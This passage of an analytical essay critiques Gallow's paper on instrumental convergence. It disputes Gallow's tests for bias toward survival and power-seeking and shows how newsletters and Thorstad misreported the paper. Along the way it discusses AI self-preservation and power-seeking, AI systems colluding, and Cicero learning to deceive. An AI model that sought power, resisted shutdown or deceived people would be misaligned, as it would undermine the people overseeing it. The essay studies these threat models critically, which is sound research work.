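One defense of the verdict is that Gallow may mean the thesis fails for most items on Bostrom's list, since the paper supports only one of the five. But failing to find a bias does not show that there is none. In the abstract, Gallow correctly reports only not finding biases towards the others.

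The other defence is better. A prediction of catastrophe is about the situation a real superintelligence would be in. Resources might be useful in a wide range of situations but not in that one, and the people making the prediction have to show that they would be useful there. This is a strong reason to call the thesis insufficient for predicting a catastrophe, but not to call it mostly false. The paper's main conclusion, that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's fears, doesn't depend on the thesis being mostly false.

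### One in four or one in two?

Gallow also uses two different tests for convergence as if they were the same. In the introduction, Gallow sets a weak test, which a choice among *n* options passes if its probability is above 1/*n*, and says that most items on Bostrom's list aren't convergent "even in this weak sense". But Gallow's reason is that we shouldn't assign "better than even odds" to choices that promote survival, resources and so on. Even odds normally means one half, which equals 1/*n* only when there are two options.

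Suppose an agent has four options. One is certain to lead to a particular world, and each of the others spreads its probability evenly over four worlds of its own. If the value of every world follows the same bell curve, the agent picks the certain option about 35 per cent of the time and each of the others about 22 per cent. Suppose also that the certain option is the one that protects the agent's survival. At 35 per cent, it passes the first test, which requires more than 25 per cent, but fails the second, which requires more than 50. So an item on Bostrom's list could be convergent in Gallow's weak sense even if the agent is less likely than not to choose it.

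No single act can pass the second test in Gallow's grand world decisions, because Proposition 3 limits the probability that a random agent chooses it to one half. This also undermines the reason for saying "mostly false". It is easy to find decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to choose a particular act, because every one-off grand world decision is an example.

Even odds can also be too easy a test. Suppose each of the four options is certain to lead to a different world, and the agent survives in three of those worlds. It picks each option a quarter of the time, so it has no bias towards any of them, but it survives 75 per cent of the time. That is convergence on survival if we look at results but not if we look at acts, and Gallow's definition is about acts.

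Gallow's June 2023 draft mixes the same tests in its introduction, but in its summary of the findings Gallow wrote that the three biases let us predict an agent's choices "with better than chance". Gallow later changed this to "with better than even odds", which is wrong for at least one of the biases. The bias towards leaving less to chance can't raise the probability of any single act above one half, and in Gallow's own example the favoured act, one of three, has a probability of 38 per cent. The examples of the other two biases do reach better than even odds, but the agent's first choice in them is between two options, so better than even odds is the same as better than chance.

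On the most charitable reading, Gallow uses "even odds" to mean an equal probability for each option. In the online discussion of the draft, Gallow defined a bias as a probability greater than 1/n, where n is the number of choices. The error is then only in the wording and affects none of the five propositions, though it can mislead a reader who takes the phrase literally.

Gallow makes a smaller mistake about Russian roulette, in saying that a sophisticated agent, which decides step by step, is more likely to take the safe option than a resolute one, which commits to a plan. The two can differ when someone has predicted their choices, as in the paperclip example, but nobody predicts them here. Both agents compare the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so if they have the same desires, they make the same first choice. With two possible rounds, about 64 per cent of either kind play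 the first. Gallow seems to assume that a resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan, which would make its figure 67 per cent. But the plans that involve playing leave more to chance, so they are less likely to be best. Correcting the mistake doesn't affect Gallow's point, because most agents still play.

### What happened to Gallow's critique in summaries

Like the theorems, the critiques change when other people summarise them. The ML Safety Newsletter listed Gallow's draft among its top safety papers of 2023, and its summary contains two arguments Gallow doesn't make. One is that other AI systems would probably counteract an AI that sought dominance, so seeking it would often be irrational. The other is that developers can train AI agents to be averse to power.

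Neither argument appears in the draft or in the later text. Gallow comes closest to the first in remarking that an agent with more options than others might cause resentment and competition, and to the second in remarking that training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task. Gallow then sets that last possibility aside and assumes for the sake of argument that the AI's desires are random. The summary omits this assumption and the paper's main results, the three biases.

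A reader quoted the summary under Gallow's draft and objected that rival AI systems might collude. The reader also doubted that training would reliably prevent bad behaviour, since Cicero, an AI built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, had still learned to deceive. These may be good objections to the summary, but they do not apply to Gallow's paper.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* also summarised the draft, which Gallow wrote on a fellowship at the center. It says the paper shows that if an agent's desires are random, "there is no reason to think" it will seek power or try to preserve itself. That is stronger than what Gallow found. Gallow says that in particular decisions, the bias towards keeping choices open may overlap with protecting one's survival or gaining power, and that the truth in the thesis may give us reasons to worry. The summary mentions none of the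 three biases.

The Center for AI Safety was careful to add that the goals of real AI systems won't be random, so the result doesn't mean that AI will never pursue power. But it then said that there are many reasons to expect AI systems to pursue "unexpected and even dangerous goals", and that the paper argues only that this wouldn't be true of agents with random goals. Gallow doesn't argue that. The paper is about which means an agent with random goals would choose, and such an agent would very probably have unexpected goals.

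Thorstad's summaries of Gallow have problems too. In 2024, Thorstad overstated the results by taking them to suggest that, if we assume little about designers, Goal Pursuit "holds only for" keeping options open, keeping one's goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow found that random agents are *more* likely to choose these things, but warned that this doesn't make those choices likely. Gallow also didn't prove that nothing else belongs on the list.

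Thorstad's 2026 summary is better because he now says that the results depend on three constraints on what an agent may desire. But he puts it under the heading "Nothing from nothing" and uses it to support the view that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without more substantive assumptions. One of those constraints, the independence condition, is itself a substantive assumption about the agent, and it is less plausible than assuming that similar worlds tend to have similar value.
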